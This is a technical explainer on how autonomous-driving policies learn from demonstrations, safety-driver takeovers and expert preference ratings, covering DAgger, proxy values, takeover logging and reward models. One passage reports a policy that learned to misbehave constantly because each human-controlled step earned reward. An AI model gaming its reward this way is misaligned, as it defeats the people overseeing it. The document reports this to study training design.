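A policy can learn to predict an expert's actions from something that accompanies them but doesn't cause them. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a camera that can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that brakes only when the light is on will predict the recorded actions very well. But it will never start braking on the road, because the light comes on only as a result of braking.

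The car's own past movement is a more common source of the problem. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a simulated city in which one policy received the car's recent path and an otherwise identical one did not. The first predicted unseen recordings better, but it drove a little more than half as far as the second and had nearly twice as many collisions on average (6.49 against 3.38, with wide variation). Bansal and colleagues describe how this can happen at a stop sign. The policy learns to stop when it sees that it has been slowing down, so when it drives by itself it never begins to slow.

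More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the brake light comes on whenever a driver brakes. Developers have to keep the system from relying on such cues. Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past movement in half of the training examples. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by letting different versions act or by asking an expert about the situations where they disagreed most.

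The fault still occurs in current systems. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note that Diffusion Planner, a recent imitation-trained model, loses nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop tests when it receives extra information about the car's own motion. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several other forms of the fault, including cars that stop and stay stopped, and notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another.

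### Manufacturing the missing recoveries

Expert drivers rarely leave their lane by accident, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to get back into it. Bansal and colleagues created the missing examples for ChauffeurNet. Their planner received a top-down drawing of the road, the route, the traffic lights and other road users instead of camera images, which made the recordings easy to alter. They took a recorded stretch of driving, shifted the car at its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path from there back to the original end point. Each altered example counted for a tenth as much as a real one, so that the policy would not learn to swerve.

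Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles. The team kept these and added penalties for both, which let the policy learn from failures that no expert had demonstrated. They also switched off the imitation part of the objective for a random half of the examples to give the penalties more influence.

All the versions the team tested could stop at signs and red lights and stay in lane. The team then tried harder situations, with 20 variations of each. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a curve, the version trained by pure cloning never recovered. Adding the altered examples raised the recovery rate to half, and the final version recovered every time. When a parked car blocked part of the road, the final version hit it in 10% of cases, while every other version hit it about half the time. Behind a slow car, the final version did worse than one of the simpler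 versions, sometimes grazing the edge of the road while trying to pass. Twenty variations is a small number, but the team also ran the final version on a real car and saw the same behaviours.

On 10,000 recorded examples, pure cloning predicted the expert's path more accurately than the project's final version did, but the cloned policy could not recover. A team that judged the policies only by prediction error would have chosen the cloned one.

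### Adding a reward

ChauffeurNet learned from fixed recordings. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts in a simulator during training, receives a reward for what happens, and adjusts itself to earn more. Lu and colleagues, also at Waymo, combined this with cloning by maximising

E[Σ *γᵗR*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)] + *λ* E[log π(*a* | *s*)]

The first term is the expected total reward in simulation, with *γ* giving later rewards slightly less weight. The second is the cloning objective, weighted by *λ*. Both terms guide the policy in familiar situations, but where experts gave no demonstrations, the policy learns mainly from the reward.

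The reward only penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, and the penalty grows as the gap shrinks. The team did not define good driving further because the demonstrations could supply the rest.

"Imitation Is Not Enough" combines imitation with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco cut into ten-second segments. A separate model, trained on human labels, estimated how likely Waymo's planner was to have a collision or near miss in each segment. On the hardest segments by this estimate, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone and about 40% fewer than reinforcement learning alone. The policy trained only on rewards also swerved and accelerated abruptly, so adding demonstrations made the driving smoother as well as safer.

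A failure here meant a collision or leaving the road, the same two things the reward penalised. The reward had no term for red lights or stop signs, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the policy obeys them. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the policy, so the simulator produces some unrealistic collisions and misses others that could happen on the road.

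### Inferring what the demonstrator wanted

Lu and colleagues wrote their reward by hand, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers one from the demonstrations. Developers choose features that might matter to the demonstrator, such as clearance and delay, and search for weights that make the demonstrated paths score better than the alternatives. A common version assumes that a driver chooses a path with a probability proportional to exp(*R*), where *R* is the path's total reward. Better paths are then more likely, but the driver can still make mistakes.

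The invented cyclist example from the discussion of costs shows how this works. Crossing the centre line carried a total penalty of 6.5 points, while squeezing past left the cyclist half a metre short of the desired clearance. If an instructor crosses the line, the penalty for missing clearance must be above 13 points a metre, assuming the other penalties are right and the instructor is consistent. If the instructor squeezes past on another road, where doing so leaves the cyclist only 0.2 metres short, the penalty must be below 32.5 points a metre. Further demonstrations would narrow the range.

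This could give developers the numbers that experts find hard to state. People can also read and dispute the inferred weights, and a reward may still apply on a road where copying the instructor's steering would not work. But the inference can only account for the listed features. If the instructor crossed the line because the cyclist was a child, and nobody included the cyclist's age, the method will attribute the whole effect to clearance.

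Many recent versions replace the list of features with a second network. They train this network to tell the policy's driving from the expert's, and reward the policy when the network can't. Designers no longer have to choose features, but they lose the readable weights.

In an early example from aviation, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) credits Abbeel and colleagues with using pilots' demonstrations in 2007 to develop autonomous helicopter flight. They used the demonstrations both to learn how the aircraft responds to its controls and to infer the reward, which significantly improved performance.

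### Driving models in 2025 and 2026

Most end-to-end driving models still begin with imitation, according to Ren and colleagues. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* describes a second stage in which developers use reinforcement learning and rare cases to make the policy safer than the drivers it copied. *SimWAM* (2026) lists several recent models that add reinforcement learning in this way and applies it directly to the part of its own model that generates the car's path.

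Canevaro and colleagues, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, tested how much the training method matters by training the same small network in four ways on nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of human driving in four cities. Scores on the benchmark run from 0 to 100.

| Training method | Other traffic replays the recording | Other traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.64 | 32.36 |
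| Inverse reinforcement learning with a second network | 51.74 | 58.74 |
| Cloning combined with reinforcement learning, as in Lu and colleagues | 77.19 | 78.05 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for staying close to the expert | 90.38 | 86.51 |

In the last method, which the paper introduces, the policy drives in a simulator and gets a higher reward the closer it stays to the recorded driver's position and speed. The reward allows larger deviations at higher speeds. When the policy drifts, it gets a higher reward for coming back, so it practises the recoveries that the recordings lack. Without the adjustment for speed, the score in reactive traffic fell from 86.51 to 47.58.

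The table understates how well cloning can perform. Flow Planner, a larger imitation-trained model, scores 83.31 in reactive traffic, so the new method leads its best rival by about 3 points, compared with 54 over the cloning model in the table. The new method also still depends on the quality of the demonstrations, and its failures include braking late and overshooting turns.

*DriveZero* (2026) uses no human driving demonstrations. One model learns to drive by reinforcement learning and then teaches a second, which relies only on cameras. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built on real driving data, the second model scored 94.8, the same as the human driver. This suggests that a good policy need not start from demonstrations, at least for what the benchmark measures. Expert knowledge is still needed to decide what the first model's reward should count, which brings the same difficulties as writing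 cost functions by hand. *Physical AI* also reports the opposite case, in which policies trained on human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the comparison could not.

Reinforcement learning lets a policy make its mistakes in simulation, where the other cars replay a recording or follow fairly simple rules. On a real road, the safety driver is usually the first person to deal with a mistake. The driver's response is a kind of demonstration that ordinary recordings lack.

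## Learning from takeovers and corrections

A takeover is the moment a person takes control from an automated system, and a correction is what the person does next, if developers use it as training data. Corrections provide examples of recovery that expert recordings lack, and they take little extra effort to collect because any fleet supervised by people produces takeovers during normal operation. Interpreting them is difficult. If a driver brakes half a second before a collision, developers can tell that something went wrong, but not what the car should have done five seconds earlier.

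### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

The oldest widely used method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2010. It works in rounds:

1. An expert performs the task, and developers train a first policy on the recording by behaviour cloning.
2. The policy performs the task itself and makes mistakes, which take it into situations the expert never met.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the right action.
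4. Developers add the labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the policy that does best in validation is kept. In the early rounds, the expert may also choose some of the actions, because a poor first policy can waste time in situations that a better one would never reach.

With plain cloning, compounding errors can make the added cost grow with the square of the number of steps, *T*. To see why DAgger's bound grows only in proportion to *T*, imagine a drive in which the policy controls the car for the first part and the expert finishes. Now let the policy make one more decision before the expert steps in. If it chooses what the expert would have chosen, nothing changes. If it chooses differently, the expert has to recover, and the total cost rises by at most some amount *u*. When the policy disagrees with the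 expert in a fraction *ε* of the situations it reaches, each extra decision therefore adds at most *uε* on average. Going from a drive controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the policy takes *T* such changes, so

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uTε*

For a drive of 600 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand and a *u* of 5, the added cost is at most 3, compared with 360 under the quadratic bound.

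Here, however, *ε* is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, which DAgger's extra labels are meant to reduce. Ross and colleagues prove that they do so for a class of simple training objectives, after a number of rounds that grows roughly with the length of the task. The training objectives of the neural networks in current cars fall outside that class. The bound also gives no improvement if mistakes are unrecoverable, because *u* can then be as large as the number of steps left.

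One experiment tested DAgger in a kart-racing game, on a track floating in space from which the kart could fall. Each round of DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost stopped falling after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. Cloning did not improve with more of the human player's laps, since the laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries from mistakes.

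### Letting the driver decide when to step in

Labelling is awkward in a moving car because the expert has to turn a steering wheel that may have no effect while the policy steers the car elsewhere. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people steer well only when they can feel the result, and that a system which keeps switching control between person and policy feels as if its controls are lagging. They compare this with pilots who overcorrect and set an aircraft oscillating.

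In the human-gated version, the expert watches the policy drive and takes over when they judge that the car has entered an unsafe situation. The expert has sole control until the car is safe again, then hands control back to the policy. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries are added to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the policy had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart. They started every method from the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 labels, and added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. For the tests on a real car, they simulated the obstacles, which one driver could see and steered around using a second wheel while a safety driver watched the real surroundings. The cloned policy had one collision and six road departures in about a kilometre, DAgger's policy had one of each over a similar distance,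 and HG-DAgger's had none. Kelly and colleagues warn that so little driving limits the statistical significance of the result, and they treat it only as a reason to test further.

They also used the takeovers to learn when to distrust the policy. They trained several networks together and measured how much their outputs differed, a quantity they call doubt. They set a threshold at the average doubt during the most recent quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the policy collided about 12 times as often when it started in situations above the threshold as in those below it. A developer could use such a threshold to hand control to a more cautious system.

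Other versions of DAgger let the system call for the expert, so the person does not have to watch constantly, but they rely on the system to judge risk well. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) concludes that the timing of these requests affects both the quality of the corrections and how much the policy improves. HG-DAgger relies on the person's judgement instead, and Kelly and colleagues say it does not suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly recognise danger and respond.

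### Scoring the takeover itself

HG-DAgger copies the expert's corrections, so it can only be as good as they are. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to fix it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a policy that copies the driver learns to slam on the brakes, when it would be better to learn not to get so close.

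Luo and colleagues train the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. Because reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account, the penalty also lowers the value of the earlier actions that led to the takeover. The policy can therefore learn to slow down early enough, even if no driver ever showed it how. Luo and colleagues did not test the method on a car, but they report that in simulated tasks such as walking and handling objects it performed two to three times better on average than the best DAgger variants, with a larger advantage when the expert was poor.

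The method relies on people being more likely to take over when the policy is doing badly. If a driver always takes over before a certain roundabout out of habit, the policy gets a penalty there however well it drives.

A badly chosen reward can encourage takeovers. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo et al., 2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which every step under human control earned a reward of +1. The policy learned to misbehave all the time because this kept the person in control and so earned more reward.

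Their solution is to label actions instead of rewarding outcomes. While the person drives, the system records both the person's action *aₕ* and the action *aₙ* that the policy would have taken. The policy has a second network that estimates a value *Q* for each action in each situation *s*, and training minimises

(*Q*(*s*, *aₕ*) − 1)² + (*Q*(*s*, *aₙ*) + 1)²

This pushes the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the overridden action towards −1. Another term spreads these values to steps without labels by pulling each action's value towards *γ* times the best value available in the next situation. If *γ* is 0.99, for example, an action ten steps before a situation worth 1 gets a value of about 0.90. The policy then learns to choose the actions with the highest values.

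The approach needs no hand-written reward function, but it applies the −1 only to what the policy would have done while the person was driving. It does not separately penalise the earlier choices that made the takeover necessary, whereas the method of Luo and colleagues does. It also treats every step without a takeover as acceptable, which is true only if the person is paying attention.

### Training a real car in under three hours

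In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined proxy values with a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the spread of possible outcomes as well as their average. In a driving simulator, they compared the resulting method, H-DSAC, with several other ways of using human driving. The three interactive methods in the table each had 50,000 steps of experience, including the steps driven by a person.

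| Method | Steps driven by a person | Test drives that reached the destination | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 50,000 | 0% | 0.12 |
| HG-DAgger | 34,900 | 30% | 2.10 |
| Proxy value propagation | 15,700 | 80% | 0.65 |
| H-DSAC | 14,800 | 83% | 0.31 |
| Human demonstrator | – | 97% | 0.39 |

The difference between H-DSAC and plain proxy values in reaching the destination is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the table supports the general approach more strongly than this version of it. Human supervision also made training much safer. The same reinforcement learning algorithm without a person collided about 7,400 times in a million steps, while H-DSAC collided about 32 times in 50,000, roughly a twelfth of the rate.

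Li and colleagues then trained a real vehicle from scratch on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, bicycles and cars. The policy received the vehicle's speed and position in its lane, 240 distance readings derived from a laser scanner, and the next 30 points on its route. A driver could take over with a button, the wheel or the pedals. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which is about two hours and 47 minutes, although the paper gives it as about two hours.

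For the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle moved almost at random and the driver took over often. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, though its speed still oscillated. Takeovers jumped at about 50,000 steps, when the team introduced harder situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and then fell again. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete the training route without help. In later tests it stopped for a crossing pedestrian, and on a second route it had not trained on, it steered around an obstacle and got through a busy intersection.

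This is a striking result for a single morning's driving, although separate software turned the laser data into distances, so the vehicle did not have to learn that step. Li and colleagues tried no other method on the vehicle, and they describe individual manoeuvres instead of giving a failure rate over many laps. The experiment shows that a car can learn from takeovers on real roads, but gives little evidence of how safely it drives afterwards.

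### Late and needless takeovers

Ordinary drivers give less reliable corrections than researchers supervising their own experiments. They react late, overreact, and take over for reasons unrelated to any fault. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) studied a Porsche system that controls only the car's speed, using map data to slow down for bends and new speed limits. In an earlier road study of the same system, drivers recorded their reasons for stepping in, and the most common was that they preferred a different speed.

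Their algorithm learns a speed profile for each stretch of road from these interventions. It extends each pedal input backwards along the road by half its length, up to three seconds' driving, to allow for late reactions. It then averages the result with the original profile to allow for overreaction. The team tested it in a moving-base simulator with 43 people who regularly used driver assistance. Average satisfaction with the system rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and satisfaction with its speed rose from 3.06 to 4.14. Everyone tried the original system first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The system also learned from accidental inputs, which the drivers who made them found irritating to undo.

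In *DTCCL*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that many takeovers of autonomous buses on fixed routes were casual and unrelated to the quality of the driving. To filter these out, they reconstructed each event in a simulator, let the policy drive it again, and kept only the 756 cases in which the policy consistently failed. In one of them, the bus had correctly detected a red light but still planned to drive through it.

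Yang and colleagues used these failures to retrain the policy and tested it on more than 2,500 scenarios from past takeovers. Copying the drivers' corrections raised an overall driving score from 44.56 to 51.53. The full method, which also adds safe and unsafe variations of each scene and trains the network to tell them apart, raised it to 69.66. Screening by replay is sensible, but it discards any real failure that the simulator cannot reproduce, such as one caused by a pedestrian's gesture that the reconstruction leaves out.

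### A worked case from production cars

Ren and colleagues tackle late and needless takeovers together. Their data come from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that use the team's 32-path planner. Whenever a driver takes over, the car saves the 30 seconds before and after. Navigation errors such as missed turns account for 35.8% of the takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. After the team removed incomplete recordings, 11,162 takeover segments remained.

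The simplest way to use takeovers is direct imitation, which trains the planner to reproduce what the car and then the driver did. The planner also copies the driver's mistakes, learning to swerve late if the driver did, or to abandon a sound plan if the driver took over for no good reason. Ren and colleagues therefore list other paths the car might have taken and train a separate network, the scorer, to judge them.

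Some of the candidates are the driver's correction shifted earlier in time. The team makes five such versions, shifted by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. For example, if the driver began to swerve four seconds after the moment in question, the 1.5-second shift produces a path on which the swerve begins after 2.5 seconds. If a shifted path's starting speed differs from the car's actual speed by more than 5 metres per second, or its starting direction differs from the car's heading by more than 30 degrees, the team replaces it with a random variation of the recorded path. Even so, some of the shifted paths run off the road.

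The other candidates start from the model's own plans, in case the driver had no need to take over or the earlier correction does not fit the road. The team makes three random variants of each plan by stretching or shrinking the whole path lengthwise and sideways. With the originals included, the 32 plans give 32 × (3 + 1) = 128 candidates. The recorded path and the five shifted corrections bring the total to 134.

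The scorer learns from two objectives. One rewards it for giving the highest score to the candidate closest to the recorded path. This makes sense for normal driving and for the driver's actions after a takeover, but in the six seconds before one, the recorded path is suspect, so there this objective counts only a tenth as much. The other objective applies only in those six seconds, and lowers the score of the recorded path relative to the alternatives:

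*L* = E[log(1 + exp(*s*(τ\*) − *s̃*))], where *s̃* = log((1/*M*) Σ exp(*s*(τᵢ)))

Here *s*(τ\*) is the score of the recorded path, and *s̃* is a kind of average over the *M* alternatives τᵢ that gives more weight to high-scoring ones. The loss is about 2.13 if the recorded path scores 2 points above this average and about 0.13 if it scores 2 points below.

Ren and colleagues call this an unpaired preference loss because it does not pair the recorded path with a particular alternative labelled as better. The car did not drive the alternatives, so their outcomes are unknown. *CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) instead uses paired preferences, treating the driver's correction as better than what the model did before it. That is reasonable when the driver reacts well, but when the correction comes late, the model is still trained to follow it.

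Finally, the team uses the scorer to revise the training targets. It replaces a recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the best candidate scores more than 0.1 higher. This changes about a third of the targets in that period. The team then retrains only the parts of the planner that propose and rank paths. The car doesn't run the scorer, so it needs no extra computing power.

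### What the method gained

The team tested the planners on takeover scenes that they had kept out of training. They rebuilt the recorded scenes with 4D Gaussian splatting, which lets a simulator show what the car's sensors would have picked up from a slightly different position. Of 596 scenarios, 587 ran without hardware problems for every method in the main comparison. Readers can calculate the number of scenarios in each category from the reported percentages.

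| Type of scenario | Valid scenarios | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
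| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Direct imitation failed five more scenarios than the deployed model when another vehicle cut in, and one more when the car had to pass an obstacle. This fits the idea that copying drivers can spoil sound behaviour, but the differences are small. The overall gain is more convincing, with 171 failed scenarios for the deployed model, 145 for direct imitation and 108 for the new method. In one scene, the deployed model braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared when a pedestrian stepped into the car's path, and hit them. The retrained model braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 metres per second squared, and almost stopped.

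The team also removed or changed parts of the method, one at a time. The number of valid scenarios differed slightly in these tests, so the last column gives the full method's result on the same scenarios.

| Change | Success | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| No random variants of the model's plans | 73.23% | 81.48% |
| Five variants of each plan instead of three | 78.62% | 81.48% |
| One shifted correction instead of five | 75.25% | 81.48% |
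| Three shifted corrections instead of five | 75.93% | 81.48% |
| Scorer trained only to match recorded paths | 77.16% | 81.39% |
| Paired preferences instead of unpaired ones | 76.31% | 81.39% |
| Targets replaced whenever any candidate scores higher | 79.36% | 81.39% |

Every part seems to help, and so does caution in replacing targets. Without the time window and the 0.1 margin, the scorer replaced 77.87% of the targets and the planner did slightly worse. It is hard to explain why going from one shifted correction to three gained less than a point, while going from three to five gained more than five points. Ren and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, so readers can't tell how much the results would change if the same planner were trained again.

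The simulator is also limited because the surrounding traffic replays its recorded movements, so other drivers can't brake when the car does something new. The checks the team lists cover collisions, kerbs and whether the planner produced a valid path, but not whether the car followed the route, even though navigation problems caused more takeovers than anything else. All the scenarios come from takeovers, so they don't show whether the retrained planner drives as well as before in ordinary traffic. Ren and colleagues report no results from the road, which they would need to confirm the improvement.

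### Why fewer takeovers need not mean safer driving

The number of takeovers, which developers often want to use as a measure of progress, gives a prevented crash and a needless touch of the pedal equal weight. Suppose drivers take over ten times in 1,000 miles, twice to prevent a crash and eight times needlessly. After an update, they take over four times over the same distance, three of them to prevent a crash. The count has fallen by 60% even though the car has become more dangerous.

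A large share of takeovers may be unnecessary. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the deployed model got through 416 of the 587 reconstructed takeovers without a driver's help. This suggests that most of the takeovers did not prevent a crash, though the replayed traffic makes the figure uncertain, and some of those drivers may have been correcting a wrong turn.

A system can also reduce takeovers by giving people what they want. In the study by Schwager and colleagues, drivers spent 54.68% of the time overriding the original system and 22.97% overriding the one that learned from them. The original never exceeded the speed limit, but the adapted version could do so where the driver had previously pressed the accelerator, which left the driver no reason to intervene. The study measured satisfaction, so this counts as a success, but a road safety engineer might consider it a problem.

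In robotics, human intervention and success rate can fall together. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training a robot arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. With a method that relies on a human operator, the share of human intervention was 54.03% and the success rate was 83.67%. A method that recovers automatically from some failures reduced intervention to 14.29%, but its success rate was only 73.67%. Their own method reduced intervention further, to 0.77%, and had a success rate of 89.67%. Less intervention can therefore accompany either better or worse results, so the number of interventions alone does not show whether performance has improved.

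The number of takeovers also depends on the safety drivers and the roads. It can fall if a company tells its drivers to wait longer before taking over or moves its cars to quieter streets, or if the drivers stop paying close attention. A car with nobody at the wheel has no takeovers, even when it makes a mistake such as driving past a stopped school bus. *Physical AI* notes that fewer interventions cost less, but that withholding help a machine needs can make it less safe.

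Takeover counts are more useful for comparing two versions of the software on the same routes, with the same instructions to drivers, after sorting the takeovers by cause. Developers can also replay each takeover to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, as Yang and colleagues did with the buses. Even then, takeovers are better evidence of where the system fails than of how often it would crash without a driver.

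### What a takeover log must record

Both training and counting depend on what the car saves. A log that holds only the time and place of each takeover supports neither.

| What to record | Why developers need it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data from well before the takeover until well after it | The cause usually comes before the driver reacts |
| The policy's plans, including those it did not carry out | To judge whether the driver needed to act, and to build alternatives |
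| The person's steering and pedal inputs, and the moment of handing back | To separate the correction from ordinary manual driving |
| Who or what started the takeover, and the reason | To separate faults from preferences, accidents and requests by the system |
| The policy's doubt, and where the driver was looking | To learn when the policy is unreliable and what the driver noticed |
| Software version, road conditions and distance driven without a takeover | To compare counts fairly |

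How much to record around a takeover depends on how the recording will be used. The buses in Yang and colleagues' study log a takeover when 30 consecutive frames of automated driving are followed by 20 of manual driving, which filters out brief touches of the controls. The team is especially careful to keep the frames before the takeover, since emergency manoeuvres may distort those after it. Ren and colleagues need a longer recording because they shift corrections 2.5 seconds earlier and fill the resulting gap at the end of the path with the car's later movements. For proxy values, the policy must also keep calculating its own actions while the person drives, so that those actions can be marked as wrong.

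Most data about a takeover only needs to be stored. Fang and colleagues automatically recorded even the driver's gaze when they collected takeovers in a virtual-reality simulator. The driver's reason for taking over is harder to get because no sensor measures it. The driver can state it aloud straight afterwards, and engineers can then replay the event to test whether the stated danger was real. Without the reason, an engineer may spend a week fixing a lane change that was safe but made one driver nervous.

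Even a complete log of takeovers leaves out the times when the driver should have taken over but didn't. If a driver lets the car pass a cyclist too closely, methods that treat the absence of a takeover as approval will count the pass as good driving. To find such cases, an expert has to review driving that nobody interrupted.

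## Learning from experts' ratings and choices

Even when nobody interrupted a drive, developers can look for faults in it by showing experts recordings or planned paths and asking them to rate each one or choose the one they prefer. These ratings and choices are called preference data.

Judging is sometimes easier than demonstrating. To demonstrate how to avoid a scooter that falls into the lane, a driver has to be there when it falls. A rater at a desk can compare two ways of avoiding it and replay both as often as needed. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Reasonable Crowd* that demonstrations are more realistic but hard to obtain for rare or dangerous situations, whereas a simulator can produce several ways of handling the same situation. They add that people find it hard to judge speed and comfort from a simulation. A choice also shows only which option is better, so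 if both are poor, the policy still has no good example to follow.

### From choices to a reward

Developers usually turn choices into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a score *r* and assumes that people choose option A over option B with probability

*P*(A over B) = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Suppose crossing the centre line to pass a cyclist scores 2 and squeezing past within the lane scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that 82% of choices will favour crossing the line. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

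Developers can also work backwards from people's choices to the difference in scores. If 10 of 14 people choose one video, the difference is log(10/4), or about 0.92. If all 14 choose it, the difference would be infinite, so developers fit the scores to many overlapping comparisons at once and penalise extreme values.

Developers train a network called a reward model to score paths that nobody has compared. For each recorded choice, training lowers the loss, −log *P*(chosen over rejected). In the cyclist example, the loss is 0.20 if the rater chose to cross the line and 1.70 if the rater chose to squeeze past. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce paths that score highly under the reward model. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the original policy, because the reward model is unreliable for paths unlike those the raters saw.

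Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023. Suppose training maximises the reward minus *β* times a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference policy. The best possible policy then gives each path *a* a probability proportional to π_ref(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/*β*). Solving this for the reward gives

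*r*(*a*) = *β* log(π(*a*)/π_ref(*a*)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every path in a given situation, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference between two rewards. For a preferred path *a_w* and a rejected path *a_l*, the quantity to minimise becomes

*L* = −log σ(*β*[log(π(*a_w*)/π_ref(*a_w*)) − log(π(*a_l*)/π_ref(*a_l*))])

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)). If *β* is 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred path and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.63, so training continues to push them apart. The loss depends on the relative change, which means that the probability of a good path can fall as long as that of the bad one falls faster. Developers therefore often add a further penalty to keep the policy close to the reference.

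### Waymo's ratings of rare scenes

Waymo's end-to-end data set includes human ratings of possible paths through its rare scenes. Xu and colleagues call the raters trained and expert, but their description of the labelling does not include the number of raters or how often they agreed.

The rater first finds the earliest moment at which the critical event is visible. A model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows these down, usually to fewer than 12. The rater then selects three, at least one of which must be good. The rater sees the camera images, the map and the other road users, and can play the scene forward to check each path against what the others did. This makes collisions easier to spot, but also gives the rater information no driver would have had at the time.

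Each path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 points for a safety, traffic-law or reaction-time violation and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving, and may deduct more when several faults coincide. On the fixed deductions alone, a path whose only fault is a safety violation scores 8, the same as a safe path with both unnecessary braking and inefficient driving, whereas a rulebook that ranked safety first would always place the safe path higher.

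A planner under test rarely proposes exactly one of the rated paths, so Waymo's rater feedback score measures how close its plan comes to them. At 3 and 5 seconds into the plan, the software draws a box around the car's position on each rated path. For a car travelling at 11 metres per second or more, the box at 3 seconds extends 1 metre to each side and 4 metres ahead and behind. At 5 seconds, the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. They shrink at lower speeds, to half that size at walking pace. A plan inside the box gets the path's full rating, and a plan outside it gets

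rating × 0.1^(*d* − 1)

where *d* is the distance from the rated path divided by the box's limit, in whichever direction gives the larger result. The software takes the best score from the three rated paths, averages the results for the two times, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

For example, suppose a fast-moving car's plan runs 1.5 metres to the left of a path rated 10, with no other rated path nearby. At 3 seconds, *d* is 1.5 and the score is about 3.2. At 5 seconds, the plan is inside the box and scores 10, so the final score is about 6.6.

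The rater never judges the plan itself, which is a serious weakness for safety. A plan can pass 0.9 metres closer to a cyclist than the rated path does and still get the full rating. Because the minimum rating is 4, a bad plan and a much worse one can also get the same rating.

The rater feedback score captures something that distance from the recorded drive misses. Among 19 submissions, the two measures were only loosely related, and one model that stayed very close to the recorded drives had a much lower rater feedback score than most. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) explains that the overall score averages eleven categories of scene, so an uncommon category counts as much as a common one. Poutine, the best model that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, scored 7.986. Its developers used the rater feedback score as the training reward, so part of its lead may come from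 training on the same measure used to test it.

### Where a crowd of drivers agrees

Helou and colleagues, most of them at the driverless-car company Motional, had ordinary drivers, instead of trained raters, compare examples of driving. They recruited 65 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants had to report more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America, have a good record on the site and pass a test of easy comparisons. They watched pairs of videos from a 3D simulator and picked the more reasonable driving in each pair. Each pair showed a car handling the same traffic situation in two ways. The team collected 40,560 choices on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

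| Share of people who chose the more popular video | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 11% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 9% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 19% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 16% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 45% |

Agreement exceeded 90% on fewer than half of the pairs. The team deliberately included hard comparisons, so everyday driving would probably produce more agreement. Some of the disagreement arose because the videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something. Even so, raters split 29 to 5 on a pair that compared a collision with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, to a collision with a vehicle.

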